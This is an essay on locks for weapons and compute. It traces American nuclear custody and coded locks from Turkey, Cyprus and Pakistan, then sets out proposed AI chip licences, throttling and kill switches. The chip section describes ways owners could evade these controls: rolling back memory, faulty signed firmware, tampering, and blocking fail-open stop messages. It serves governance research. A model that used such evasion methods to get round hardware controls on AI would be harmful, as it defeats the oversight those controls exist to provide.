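After France and other allies declined to host American Jupiter ballistic missiles, Turkey agreed in October 1959 to take fifteen near Izmir. American bombs had reached Turkey that February and Honest John rockets in May, according to the National Security Archive. In May 1960 Turkish officers overthrew their government. Staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy later told the State Department that General Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, had twice almost ordered all the weapons out of the country. Norstad denied this and said his headquarters had only checked that its routine evacuation plans were up to date.

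In early 1959, Henry Owen, a State Department planner, wrote that the Jupiters, once deployed, "could not easily be recalled if an irresponsible Turkish government came to power". He also feared that a Turkish crew would start a general war by firing "in haste or error". A lock can help prevent a hasty launch, but it does not make a deployed missile easier to recall.

### Kennedy's order on the Jupiters

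In 1961 Under Secretary of State Chester Bowles asked Robert McNamara to make sure the Turks could never use the Jupiter missiles effectively without American cooperation. McNamara replied that the Pentagon was applying "the best feasible methods of control". The National Security Archive takes this to mean a two-key system and other controls like those on the Jupiters already in Italy. Coded locks were not ready. Even the fastest program would not have finished fitting them to the Jupiters until June 1963, and the missiles in Turkey reportedly had none when the Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962.

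Kennedy worried that if he attacked the Soviet missiles in Cuba, the Soviet Union might attack the Jupiters, and that crews in Turkey might fire back before he had decided anything. He pressed Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, to send a new order, and Nitze eventually gave way. Within an hour, History News Network reports, General Taylor told NATO's commander that nobody was to fire the Jupiters in Turkey or Italy without the president's specific authorization. Even under attack, American custodians were to "destroy or make inoperable the weapons if any attempt is made to fire them".

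Kennedy's order gave American custodians the job that tamper response later did automatically. The American key was at the launch site, so a crew that overpowered the American officer would have had the missile, the warhead and both keys. The custodian could prevent a launch by disabling the missile. But he would have had to recognize the attempt, act in time and disable a missile that Turkey considered part of its own defense, possibly while Soviet bombs were falling. With a coded lock, he would have had much less to do. Nobody tried to fire a Jupiter, so the crisis did not show whether custodians would have obeyed.

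The United States removed the missiles from Turkey as part of a bargain with the Soviet Union. On 27 October Kennedy privately made what Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls a "hedged promise" to withdraw them at a future time. His brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador that they would be gone in "four or five months" if the Soviet missiles left Cuba, according to a second National Security Archive collection. The United States also promised not to invade Cuba. It had to remove the Jupiters in Italy too, to make the Turkish part of the deal less conspicuous.

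Turkey did not know about the deal. McNamara misled the Turkish defense minister, Ilhami Sancar, by telling him that Washington had refused to discuss with the Soviets whether the Jupiters were comparable to the missiles in Cuba. He presented the withdrawal as a favor that would replace a dangerous and obsolete weapon with submarines carrying Polaris missiles. Sancar answered that the core of the problem was "Turkey's confidence in its Ally". The Turks had valued the Jupiters largely as a guarantee that the Americans would stay, which a submarine at sea could not provide in the same way. The last Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963, two months before the earliest date for finishing their locks.

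### Two armed allies near war

In July 1974 the danger came from a conflict between two countries that hosted American nuclear weapons. Cyprus, an island country with a Greek majority and a Turkish minority, lies less than 50 miles off the Turkish coast. On 15 July Greece's military junta overthrew the Cypriot president, and on 20 July Turkey invaded. Both Greece and Turkey had fighter-bombers on alert with nuclear bombs, and Greek units also had nuclear warheads on Nike Hercules air-defense missiles.

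The United States could not have held these weapons by force for long. According to the Pentagon's official history, *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank* (OSD Historical Office), the United States had no ground combat troops in either country, while Turkey's army had about 365,000 and Greece's 121,000. Greece also showed that week that it would take American military cargo when it commandeered a merchant ship towing ten barges of munitions, three of them meant for Turkey.

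The most vivid account of the weapons comes from Thomas Reed, then the Pentagon's director of telecommunications and command and control systems, who published a memoir in 2004. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Europe* (Kristensen 2005) quotes him at length. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, asked Reed whether he could talk to the American officers who held the keys. Reed reported that the officers were in charge, but that at one air base "things got a little dicier". Soldiers from the host country's army were outside the fence and wanted to get in, while their own air force was inside and wanted to keep them out. The bombs were rushed from the alert aircraft into bunkers while the opposing commanders talked under a white flag, after which both sides went to dinner.

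Reed also wrote that Schlesinger learned during the crisis that many tactical nuclear weapons had no coded locks, twelve years after Kennedy had ordered the locks. Some local commanders wanted the weapons. If they had seized an unlocked bomb, no code or comparable barrier would have stopped them from using it.

### How well Reed's story holds up

Other sources support some parts of the memoir more strongly than others. Kristensen reports that the United States took its bombs off Greek and Turkish alert aircraft and moved the Greek Nike Hercules warheads into storage. The OSD Historical Office confirms that Schlesinger gave the European Command an order when Turkish troops landed. Censors have deleted the words that describe the order, but it concerned aircraft in both countries "and from surface-to-air missiles in Greece". That wording is consistent with a removal and matches Kristensen's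 list of weapons. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, told the British foreign secretary that the nuclear weapons in both countries "had been secured", according to a British record in the National Security Archive collection.

The standoff at the fence has much weaker support. Reed was in Washington and wrote thirty years later. Neither the released text of the official history nor the archive's collection describes it, though passages deleted from the history may confirm it. The standoff is plausible, because the Greek junta was collapsing and its army was divided, but the part of Reed's account that Kristensen quotes does not identify the country.

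Later events fit the claim about missing locks. In June 1975, NATO's Nuclear Planning Group referred vaguely to "actions" to improve the security of nuclear weapons in Europe. Kristensen writes that all American tactical weapons had permissive action links by the end of 1976, more than two years after the crisis and more than fourteen after Kennedy's order. Even then, many of the links were still the old mechanical combination locks. Kristensen also attributes the new urgency to a wave of terrorist attacks in Europe and a review of American weapons in the Pacific, so Cyprus was probably not the only cause.

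### Why the weapons stayed

A bomb moved from an aircraft to a bunker takes longer to use, but it is still in the host's territory. American officials considered going further. On 21 July Schlesinger and Kissinger debated a step whose description the OSD Historical Office's censors have also deleted. All that survives is that the Soviets would need to be informed and would regard it as "quite a plum". That afternoon Washington threatened Greece and Turkey with a consequence, also deleted, if they did not accept a cease-fire within twelve hours. Withdrawing the nuclear weapons would fit both passages, though this is only an inference.

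Greece pulled its forces out of NATO's military command in August. Kristensen attributes this partly to the way the Americans had handled the weapons, which Greece saw as favoring Turkey. The official history instead gives the reason Greece offered at the time, NATO's failure to stop the Turkish invasion. Greece kept its seat in the Nuclear Planning Group. The Ford administration considered removing all its weapons from Greece but decided against it because the State Department warned that this would alienate the Greeks further. According to Kristensen, the weapons stayed until 2001.

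Turkey caused a second alarm a year later. Congress had stopped military aid because Turkey had used American equipment in Cyprus, and in July 1975 Turkey retaliated by closing American installations. It spared Incirlik, a southern air base where the United States stored nuclear weapons, because the base had a NATO role. On 9 August President Ford discussed the weapons with Schlesinger and General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Part of the record in the National Security Archive collection is secret, but the officials seem to have feared that Turkish forces would seize a storage area. Brown said that "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas" during the takeovers.

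Schlesinger proposed to tell the Turkish government that there had been some "mistake" and then "get them out". This would have required Turkey to let American aircraft leave with the weapons. Brown explained that if the American officer at the site could not reach anyone outside, he "has the discretion to start shooting". Brown wanted to change those instructions so that the officer would shoot only in an obvious raid. Turkey made no move against the weapons. A lock gives an officer who is cut off a reason to wait, since losing a locked bomb for a day need not mean losing control of its use. With an unlocked bomb, he has to decide at once whether the people approaching are lost or hostile.

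### Incirlik during the coup attempt

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdogan. Tanker aircraft from Incirlik Air Base refueled jets that the plotters were flying. After the coup failed, the authorities closed the airspace around the base, cut its outside electricity for about a week and arrested its Turkish commander, General Bekir Ercan Van. The Americans ran their part of the base on generators.

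Most estimates put about 50 American B61 bombs there, in underground vaults. The risk that a plotter would set one off was very small. He would have needed to get past the guards, enter a vault and defeat a lock that takes a twelve-digit code on bombs of this kind. The power cut did not affect the locks, which are inside the bombs. He would also have needed a suitable aircraft. Protothema's *Hey NATO, let's move those 50 US thermonuclear weapons out of Turkey* (2017), on a Greek news site, states that no aircraft based in Turkey could carry the bombs, so in a war, planes would have had to come from other American bases. But Protothema's *Time to pull US nuclear weapons out of Turkey* (2019) describes the bombs as meant for "Turkish or American aircraft".

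American custody was less secure than the locks. The officer responsible for the surrounding base was under arrest, and the Turkish government had shown that it could cut the base's power and close its airspace. The Americans would have needed its permission to fly the bombs out. No public account describes an attempt to get into the vaults, so the episode is evidence of how much the Americans depended on their host, but not of how well the locks would have resisted a thief.

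Even without the code, someone who captured a bomb could have bargained with it or taken it apart for its nuclear material and whatever its design revealed. This matters more if the holder is a government that wants its own bomb. In 1966 an American embassy officer in Ankara heard that a general and a physics professor were exploring a Turkish atomic bomb, though the National Security Archive found no sign that the work went far. In 2019 Erdogan said he could not accept that other countries had nuclear weapons while Turkey was not allowed to have them.

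### Were the locks enough?

The critics who wanted the bombs removed mostly objected to where they were stored, not to the risk that someone would crack the code. In August 2016 NTI's *Let's Get Our Nuclear Weapons Out of Turkey* compared Incirlik with the American embassy in Tehran. Iranians overran the embassy in early 1979, and the United States got it back within hours. The Carter administration considered closing it but kept it open, and that autumn Iranians took the staff hostage for 444 days. NTI drew the lesson that the United States should remove a vulnerable target after the first warning. The comparison is imperfect, since Turkey was an ally whose government had just survived the coup, but it correctly treats the location as the problem.

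Security had worried the Americans even before the coup attempt. In March 2016 they evacuated military families from the area because of the threat from the Islamic State. Another Protothema article describes work under way to strengthen the base and the area around the vaults, but argues that "new fences are not the answer". A critic in Protothema's *Concerns raised over military presence, nukes stored in Turkey* (2017) asked why a base that was unsafe for families was safe for 50 hydrogen bombs. In the same article, a former senior NATO official said that any nuclear weapons in Turkey should be removed because of instability there and across the border in Syria and Iraq. The 2019 article said there was "not much comfort" in guarded bunkers and codes.

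The argument for leaving the bombs in place is that the locks and vaults made an unauthorized explosion very unlikely, while withdrawing them would have signaled to Turkey that its ally no longer trusted it. The State Department had made a similar argument about Greece in 1974. The argument is reasonable if a nuclear explosion is the only danger that counts, but it is much weaker against theft or blackmail. A withdrawal is also easiest to arrange in quiet times, when it seems least necessary. The same questions came up again in 2019, when American and Turkish policy conflicted in Syria. The Federation of American Scientists' *Urgent* reported that year that the bombs were still at Incirlik and that rumors of their removal after the coup attempt, including a story that they had gone to Romania, were false.

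### The race between the holder and the owner

Once someone else has a locked weapon, its safety depends on whether the owner can recover or destroy it before the holder defeats the lock. In a simple model, each side has a constant chance of succeeding on any given day. If the holder would need *B* days on average and the owner *R* days, the holder succeeds first with probability *R*/(*R* + *B*). The numbers below are invented.

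| Average time to defeat the lock | Holder wins if recovery averages 10 days | Holder wins if recovery averages 300 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 91% | 99.7% |
| 100 days | 9% | 75% |
| 10,000 days | 0.1% | 3% |

A moderately good lock is therefore very useful to an owner who can act within days, but much less useful to one who must negotiate for most of a year. In 1974 the unlocked weapons would have been near the top of the table. The bombs at Incirlik in 2016 were probably near the bottom, although nobody outside the weapons program can say how long their locks would hold.

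Tamper response changes the race, because a failed attempt to bypass the lock can leave the weapon useless to the holder. But the disabled weapon is useless to the owner too, and the holder still has it, along with its nuclear material. Recovering them requires the host's consent or a military operation on the host's soil.

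## The Soviet Union and Pakistan: offering lock designs to other nuclear states

The United States could disable or move its weapons in Turkey because it owned them. It had no such power over the arsenals of other nuclear states, but an unauthorized launch by one of them could start a war that killed Americans. From about 1971, American officials therefore considered helping some of these states lock their own weapons. The recipient would set and keep the codes, so the United States would gain no veto over the weapons' use.

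### The approach to Moscow

American and Soviet negotiators began discussing limits on long-range missiles in 1969, in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. According to the State Department, early sessions also showed "a degree of mutual concern" about accidental war. The National Security Council's *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971) records President Nixon's decision that August to let his delegation conclude a separate agreement on accidental war without waiting for the rest of the talks.

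The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Accidents Measures Agreement on 30 September 1971. Each promised to maintain its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, to improve them as it thought necessary, and to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. The agreement did not require either side to install locks or explain how its safeguards worked.

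American officials first approached the Soviet Union about coded locks around 1971, but the Soviets were not interested. The public accounts are brief and disagree about what controls the Soviets already had. Thomas Reed, whose memoir described the standoff over American bombs in 1974, wrote that the Soviets had no coded locks and relied on "people watching people who watched still other people". General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the Soviet missile deployment in Cuba, implied in a 1994 book that Soviet forces did have technical controls at some point. Both could be right about different years or different weapons, since American practice also varied widely. The United States had not finished adopting the locks when it recommended them to the Soviets. In 1971 it still had no effective coded locks on its Minuteman missiles or submarines.

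RAND treats these contacts as cooperation and argues that they show the value of experts getting to know one another early. The Soviets turned down the offer, so "cooperation" overstates what happened. Later events support the argument better. The New York Times article *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, 2007) reports that when Washington began to worry about the security of Russian weapons after the Cold War, the United States and Russia declassified some warhead information to exchange safety and security methods faster.

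### Twenty questions for France, a refusal for China

Accounts also differ on how much the United States offered. Work by Feaver and by Blair indicates that it offered design details to other nuclear powers, while officials told Sanger and Broad that it had shared ideas but not technologies.

The best-known method of sharing ideas came from secret talks with France, begun in the early 1970s, about improving French warheads in general. French scientists described what they were considering, and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track. Officials called this "negative guidance", or "20 questions". It let the Americans avoid volunteering a design, but it could still reveal a great deal, because twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million.

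In the early 1990s the Clinton administration decided against sharing lock technology with China because officials feared that it would improve Chinese warheads and show how American ones worked. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the two countries did cooperate on nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil nuclear safety and security after the political opening of the early 1970s. Those subjects did not require discussing the inside of a warhead.

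### What Pakistan received

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, as the United States prepared to invade neighboring Afghanistan, American officials feared the Taliban would try to get hold of Pakistan's weapons. The Bush administration started a secret program to help Pakistan guard its arsenal and considered including coded locks.

Sanger and Broad put the cost at almost $100 million over six years, or slightly less than 1 percent of known American aid to Pakistan in that period. *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* gives about the same figure, while the Stimson Center counts more than $100 million in appropriations from 2001 to 2007. The money paid for helicopters, night-vision goggles, fences, surveillance systems and equipment for tracking nuclear material. The Center for American Progress also lists intrusion detectors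 and identification systems. Pakistani personnel trained in the United States, and work began on a training center in Pakistan, but it was far behind schedule in 2007.

The Americans could not tell how well this worked. Pakistan often refused to show them where or how it used the equipment, because that might have revealed the location of its weapons or how much bomb fuel it was making. A former official in the program told Sanger and Broad that "you are never sure what you really accomplished".

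In 2003 rumors spread that the equipment included permissive action links, which Pakistan denied. Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007) says the question was settled by the Times article, which reported that the administration had decided it could not share the links. The Times had known details of the program for more than three years but held the story at the government's request, a delay examined in Columbia Journalism Review's *The Times's Three-Year Silence* (2007). Much of the Times's account comes from unnamed officials, and it covers Washington's decisions better than Pakistan's views.

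### Why Washington withheld the lock

The legal objection came from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as well as American law. Article I forbids nuclear states to help any "non-nuclear-weapon State" make or acquire nuclear weapons, or acquire control over them. The ban on helping with control is awkward for sharing lock designs, because the purpose of a lock is to control a weapon. The treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it tested a nuclear device before 1967, so the Soviet Union, France and China qualify but Pakistan does not, even though it has nuclear weapons.

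Government scientists who wanted to share the locks could argue that a lock neither creates a weapon nor makes one more powerful. Officials at the State Department and elsewhere still ruled that the transfer would be illegal. According to a legal analysis in 2001, even giving Pakistan's weapons program protective gear would break international and American law. The U.S. government then supplied fences and helicopters, so in practice it seems to have allowed security equipment but not devices for the warheads themselves.

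In 1998, the Clinton administration also had a policy reason not to supply Pakistan with locks. It still hoped to persuade Pakistan to give up its nuclear weapons, and supplying locks would have suggested that the United States expected Pakistan to keep the weapons.

Some officials also feared that the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. This objection is strongest when it concerns the warhead around the lock. The hardest part of the design is placing the lock inside the warhead where nobody can bypass it, and an engineer can hardly explain how to do that without discussing the rest of the warhead. The concern that someone could use the design to open a stolen American bomb is weaker, because the laboratories intended the locks to resist even a thief who had the drawings.

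### The fear of a hidden switch

Pakistan's own objection, according to Sanger and Broad, was that American technology in its warheads might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the Americans turn the weapons off. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn repeated the claim from their article, so its report is not independent evidence. But the suspicion is consistent with what Pakistan's leader, General Pervez Musharraf, said publicly about American help: "We don't allow any foreign intrusion in our facilities."

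Pakistan's fear of a hidden way to disable its warheads had some technical basis. Some American locks already accepted a disabling code, so adding a hidden one would not have required a new invention. Pakistan could not have found it by trial and error, because the lock would have shut down after too many wrong codes. A remote shutdown is less plausible, since a signal would have had to reach a warhead in a guarded store. But a saboteur could have built in a part that would fail after a certain date without a signal.

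Russians had similar doubts about the American program that helped secure and dismantle the Soviet arsenal. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that some suspected the United States of using it to collect secrets or to "undermine" Russia's arsenal from within. Other former Soviet republics were more open to the help. They were giving up the weapons on their territory, so they had less reason to worry about whether those weapons would still work. Chinese officials have since raised a similar suspicion about American AI chips.

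If the United States had given Pakistan a design instead of a finished lock, Pakistani engineers could have checked it, changed it and made every part themselves. Pakistan would then have had much less reason to fear a hidden switch. But the risk to the United States would have been greater, because Pakistan would have learned more from a design than from a sealed device that it could not open without destroying it.

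### Pakistan's own codes

Pakistan had begun organizing its nuclear controls before the United States offered help in 2001. The Strategic Plans Division, the military staff that manages the arsenal, started in early 1999, according to Khan (2019) in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*. The division studied the major powers' command systems before building its own. Khan is a retired Pakistani brigadier, but he describes the locks cautiously because Pakistan keeps their details secret.

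Khan thinks Pakistani warheads probably receive their codes during assembly. The National Command Authority, a body of senior ministers and military commanders, would authorize a weapon's use, and the Strategic Plans Division would then release the code. Two or three people would have to act together to carry out the order. Khan doubts that the technology matches what the United States and the Soviet Union had during the Cold War. In a passage from his 2012 book, reproduced in *Security of Pakistani nuclear weapons*, he nevertheless calls the system reliable enough to prevent unauthorized arming or launch.

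In peacetime the codes are only one of several barriers, because Pakistan stores its warheads apart from their missiles under heavy guard. War would remove some of these barriers. The Nasr missile, which Pakistan introduced in 2011 to deter an Indian invasion, has a range of at most 60 to 70 kilometers and would have to move close to the fighting. Khan describes three ways to prepare for this:

- Pakistan could send out complete weapons, with standing instructions for their commanders if communications failed.
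- It could send out the components separately and assemble them only on orders from the top, which would leave them exposed to attack before they were ready. Khan considers this highly unlikely.
- It could keep everything in storage, which is the safest choice but does the least to deter an invasion.

He expects the system to lean toward giving field commanders some authority in advance. General Khalid Kidwai, the head of the Strategic Plans Division, had said in 2006 that "no delegation of authority concerning nuclear weapons is planned", but he had an obvious interest in reassuring his American audience and was speaking five years before the Nasr appeared. Narang also expects Pakistan to loosen its controls early in a crisis, and writes that Nasr units may have few or no physical barriers to firing once they leave storage. A retired Indian commander has suggested that India would attack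 Pakistan's communications, which gives Pakistan a strong reason not to wait until the last moment to send the codes.

### Would a safer arsenal be a more dangerous one?

Harold Agnew, who had proposed the American lock in 1960, was still arguing for it in 2007, when he told Sanger and Broad that the United States should help any country that "joins the club", including India, Pakistan, China and even Iran. He thought a government should be able to stop the people holding its weapons from using them without permission. Rivals share this interest, because an unauthorized Pakistani launch would harm India and the Indian reply would harm Pakistan. Insiders were also a real danger, since the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

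One argument against sharing lock designs is that a government with locked weapons may handle them more boldly, as American commanders in Europe did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon adds 1 unit of risk a day in storage, 100 when assembled without a lock, and 10 when assembled with one. The owner at first keeps its weapons assembled for 10 days a year.

| Lock | Days assembled | Risk in a year |
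|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 1,355 |
| Yes | 10 | 455 |
| Yes | 110 | 1,355 |
| Yes | 365 | 3,650 |

The lock cuts the risk by two-thirds if the owner's habits stay the same. If the owner feels safe enough to keep the weapons assembled for 110 days, the benefit disappears, and constant readiness makes the arsenal much more dangerous than it was without locks. A supplier who cannot control how the recipient deploys its weapons has to guess which row will apply. Pakistan already had a strong military reason to deploy the Nasr quickly in a crisis, so better locks might have changed its plans less than in the last row.

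Help with security can also free money for other purposes. Members of Congress worried that Russia would spend what it saved on modernizing its weapons, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. RAND raises a similar concern that helping China make its AI systems safer could also make them more capable. It suggests that discussing risk management or incident reporting may be safer than discussing technical subjects. The United States and the Soviet Union made much the same choice in 1971, when they agreed to report incidents but left each side to manage its own safeguards.

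### Whose code opens the lock

| Arrangement | Who can block a launch that the owner's government wants | What the owner has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign state keeps the code | The foreign state | That the code will arrive |
| A foreign state builds the lock, and the owner sets the code | Nobody, unless the builder has hidden a disabling feature | That no such feature exists |
| The owner builds the lock from a shared design | Nobody | That its own engineers would notice a flaw in the design |

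A foreign state that holds the code to a weapon's lock can block an attack ordered by the owner's government as well as an unauthorized one. Such locks are useless between rivals because no government would let an enemy decide whether its deterrent works. NATO allies could accept them because the weapons belonged to the United States.

A self-held lock requires much less of its owner. It stops thieves, rebels and disobedient officers, whom both rivals want to stop, and leaves the government free to fire. A rival can therefore offer the design without asking for any power in return, and some designers of chip locks favor open designs for a related reason. But the lock does not protect India if Pakistan's government decides to fire, or if it sends out its codes at the start of a crisis.

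A rival also can't easily tell whether a self-held lock is working. Pakistan hides its weapons and reportedly uses dummy sites, so Indian inspectors are unlikely ever to examine a warhead. Even an inspection might mislead them. A Soviet inspector who visited a Minuteman launch center before 1977 would have found a real lock and could have missed that the crew had everything needed to open it.

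## AI chip licences and off-switches: how a lock on a chip would work

An offline licence is a signed digital permit that lets an AI chip run for a limited time or amount of work without a network connection. If the permit runs out and no new one arrives, the chip stops. Researchers at CNAS and RAND outlined the idea in January 2024. A few months later, Petrie (2024) worked out the simplest version he could in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. He wanted a design that manufacturers could add to chips already in use by updating their firmware, the low-level code that runs a device.

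### The firmware licence

Each licence is a small file containing one chip's identity number, a licence number, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The regulator signs the file with a private key that nobody else has. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which can check signatures but not produce them. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, enough to run for about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for an H100.

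Suppose a chip has identity number 4471 and last used licence 17. A renewal would go as follows:

1. The owner sends the chip's identity number to the regulator by email or through a website, perhaps with a statement of what the chip is for.
2. The regulator decides whether this owner may go on using the chip. If so, it writes licence 18 for chip 4471 and signs it.
3. The owner copies the file to the chip's memory. If the data center has no outside connection, someone can carry the file in on a drive.
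4. When the old allowance runs out or the chip restarts, the firmware checks the file. The identity number must be 4471, the licence number must be higher than 17, the allowance must be a reasonable figure, and the signature must be valid.
5. If the file passes, the firmware permanently records the use of licence 18 and adds the new cycles to a meter.
6. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts until it finds another valid licence.

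Each check blocks a different way of cheating. The file fails on any other chip because the identity number is wrong. Using the file a second time fails because 18 is no longer higher than the last number on record. Changing the allowance to 10^18 cycles makes the signature invalid.

The record of used licences is hard to protect. An owner can easily rewrite ordinary flash memory, and so could restore an earlier state in which licence 18 was still unused. Petrie suggests recording the number in eFuses, tiny links that a chip can change only once. A chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 spare fuses and one fuse per licence, each licence would have to last at least 18 days to cover a five-year life. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number at every start and accept only a licence signed for that number. It would then need no record, but the regulator would have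 to sign a new licence after every restart.

The lock also depends on the firmware that does the checking. Secure boot stops a chip from starting with firmware its manufacturer has not signed, and rollback protection rejects versions older than a minimum stored in the chip. Nvidia's documentation indicates that the H100 has both. But one faulty release with a valid signature could undo the lock on every chip that accepts it. Nvidia made a similar mistake in 2021, when it limited cryptocurrency mining on a graphics card and then accidentally published a test driver that removed the limit.

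Owners with laboratory equipment are a greater threat, because they could tamper with the meter, the halting mechanism or the signature check. Petrie hoped that such attacks would be too expensive and unreliable to repeat on thousands of chips. He estimated that a proof of concept of the lock would take three months and a sturdier version six, but he did not build one. Two years later, Ansari cited an assessment that on-chip mechanisms had "low technological readiness" because no functional prototypes existed. Some of the parts do exist, such as the H100's counters for operations, memory accesses and network traffic, which RAND researchers suggested adapting to enforce a licence.

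### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

A chip with an expired licence could also keep running at reduced speed. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, tested ways to do this in a simulation of an Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor. They wanted to slow down an AI system that might be misbehaving, but the same circuits could enforce a licence.

One design restricts the chip's memory system and leaves its arithmetic units alone. Cutting a shared cache to one eighth of its size slowed a language model by 80 percent while it was reading a prompt, but by only 3 percent while it was writing the answer. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly affected writing more than reading, so a lock would need both restrictions to slow both stages. The restrictions took effect within about 80,000 cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond, and each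 needed at most about 10,000 extra one-bit storage circuits.

The simulation covered running models but not training them. An owner with five times as many chips could also make up for much of an 80 percent slowdown. More importantly, Ma and Forzani assumed that nobody could alter the chip, but the seller of a locked chip cannot rely on that.

### Thousands of small locks

To guard against physical alteration, Petrie proposed in his 2025 paper on embedded off-switches that thousands of tiny "security blocks" be scattered across the chip. Each block would control a small but essential operation, such as routing data left or right according to its address. If a block's allowance ran out, that operation would stop and the chip's results would be wrong.

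Every block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers up. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner sends to the licence issuer. The issuer signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature before increasing its allowance. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day for five years, would use about 3.7 trillion numbers. The chance that a new number would match any of them is about 1 in 10^26, so old licences effectively cannot be reused.

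Petrie made the blocks fail-closed, meaning that the chip stops working when its allowance runs out, without needing a signal. He chose this because a command to switch off might never reach a stolen chip in a shielded room.

Many locks are harder to remove than one, because an attacker has to succeed on nearly every attempt without damaging the surrounding circuits. The table uses invented success rates and assumes that the attacker must alter every block, that one mistake ruins the chip, and that the attempts are independent.

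| Chance of altering one block safely | Chip with 1 block | Chip with 1,000 blocks | Chip with 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 90% | 37% |

Even a very skilled attacker would need a lot of time. If each alteration took ten minutes, unlocking 10,000 chips that each have 1,000 blocks would take one machine about 190 years.

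These figures are too optimistic if the blocks share a weakness. A flaw in their common design or a stolen signing key would open all of them at once. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs on the same chip. Some blocks would use counters instead of random numbers, and some would use different cryptography. Others would use no cryptography and require 50 bits chosen at random from a secret list of 10,000. After five years of roughly monthly licences, an owner might have seen half the list. Petrie estimates that the owner would then need about 2^25 guesses to forge a licence for one block, or about a year at one guess a second. This estimate assumes an average request, and some requests would be easier, so the real protection would be weaker.

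The blocks would take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Designing them into the chip would be harder. Every useful path through the chip would have to pass several blocks, without delaying signals that have to arrive on time. A faulty block could stop a chip whose owner had a valid licence. Only the chip's designer could do this work, and the modified chips would take years to reach the market.

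Petrie did not report building or simulating the blocks. Ma and Forzani cite a 2026 online repository by Petrie and Peter Drotos called *Security Block Architecture*, so work on the design has continued. In a Princeton senior thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) developed a simpler switch further, writing it in a language for describing circuits before manufacture and verifying that it worked in two GPU designs. The switch would occupy less than a millionth of a chip's area and take about 1,400 cycles to check a message.

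Forzani's chip is fail-open, meaning it runs until a genuine stop message arrives, so an owner who blocked the message would keep a working chip. Forzani tried to prevent this by hiding the message in ordinary-looking sentences, but found that statistical analysis could identify those sentences. The design also stores a secret key on the chip, which someone might extract, whereas Petrie's main design stores only a public key. Forzani's switch would therefore suit willing data center operators better than unwilling buyers.

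### Flexible guarantees: checking what a chip does

Licences control whether a chip may run, but not what it computes. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) would check the computation. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a secure "guarantee processor" that sits beside the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. In the paper's preferred arrangement, all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can inspect or block them.

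Petrie and Aarne think the most promising part for outside companies to modify is the network interface controller, which connects a chip to the rest of the data center. Other companies can already replace it without redesigning the AI chip. A server's management module would be easier to replace, but it is not on the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings. The guarantee processor would also encrypt whatever left the enclosure, so that only approved chips could read it. They estimate that this encryption would take work equal to about 3 percent of a chip's computing power for the fastest links between H100s, and about 0.5 percent for the slower connection to the wider network.

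A limit on the total computation used to train a model is more complicated to enforce than a licence, because chips that exchange results can count the same operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000. The true figure is 3,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by attaching a list to the data, with a separate count for each chip that contributed. For a cluster of a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data such chips exchange.

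A developer could still try to split one large training run into several smaller ones by saving the partly trained model and loading it later as if it were new data. To slow this down, the guarantee processor could accept large amounts of outside data only if the data's digital fingerprint had been on public record for, say, three months. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run, a developer would need ten runs to reach 10^27, and the nine waits between them would take more than two years.

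Researchers have begun to test on real hardware whether outside measurements can identify what a chip is doing. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures power use in detail. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used measurements from an Nvidia H200. It cites a dataset of power recordings from that type of chip, with 930 genuine recordings and 680 adversarial ones designed to mislead. The adversarial recordings are important because an owner who wanted to break a rule would disguise the work.

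### Changing the rules

The guarantee processor would accept new rules only if enough of the authorized parties had signed them. An owner might not install an update he disliked, so Petrie and Aarne combine updates with licences. Each licence specifies the oldest permitted version of the rules, and a chip with an older version stops working.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests an update about every three months. Davidad, who originated the idea of these guarantees, proposed in his talk *flexHEG* that updates could come as often as every ten minutes, so that authorities could respond to an emergency. He also wanted the system to work in a data center that sends no data out. Updates would arrive through a data diode, a link whose hardware can carry data in only one direction.

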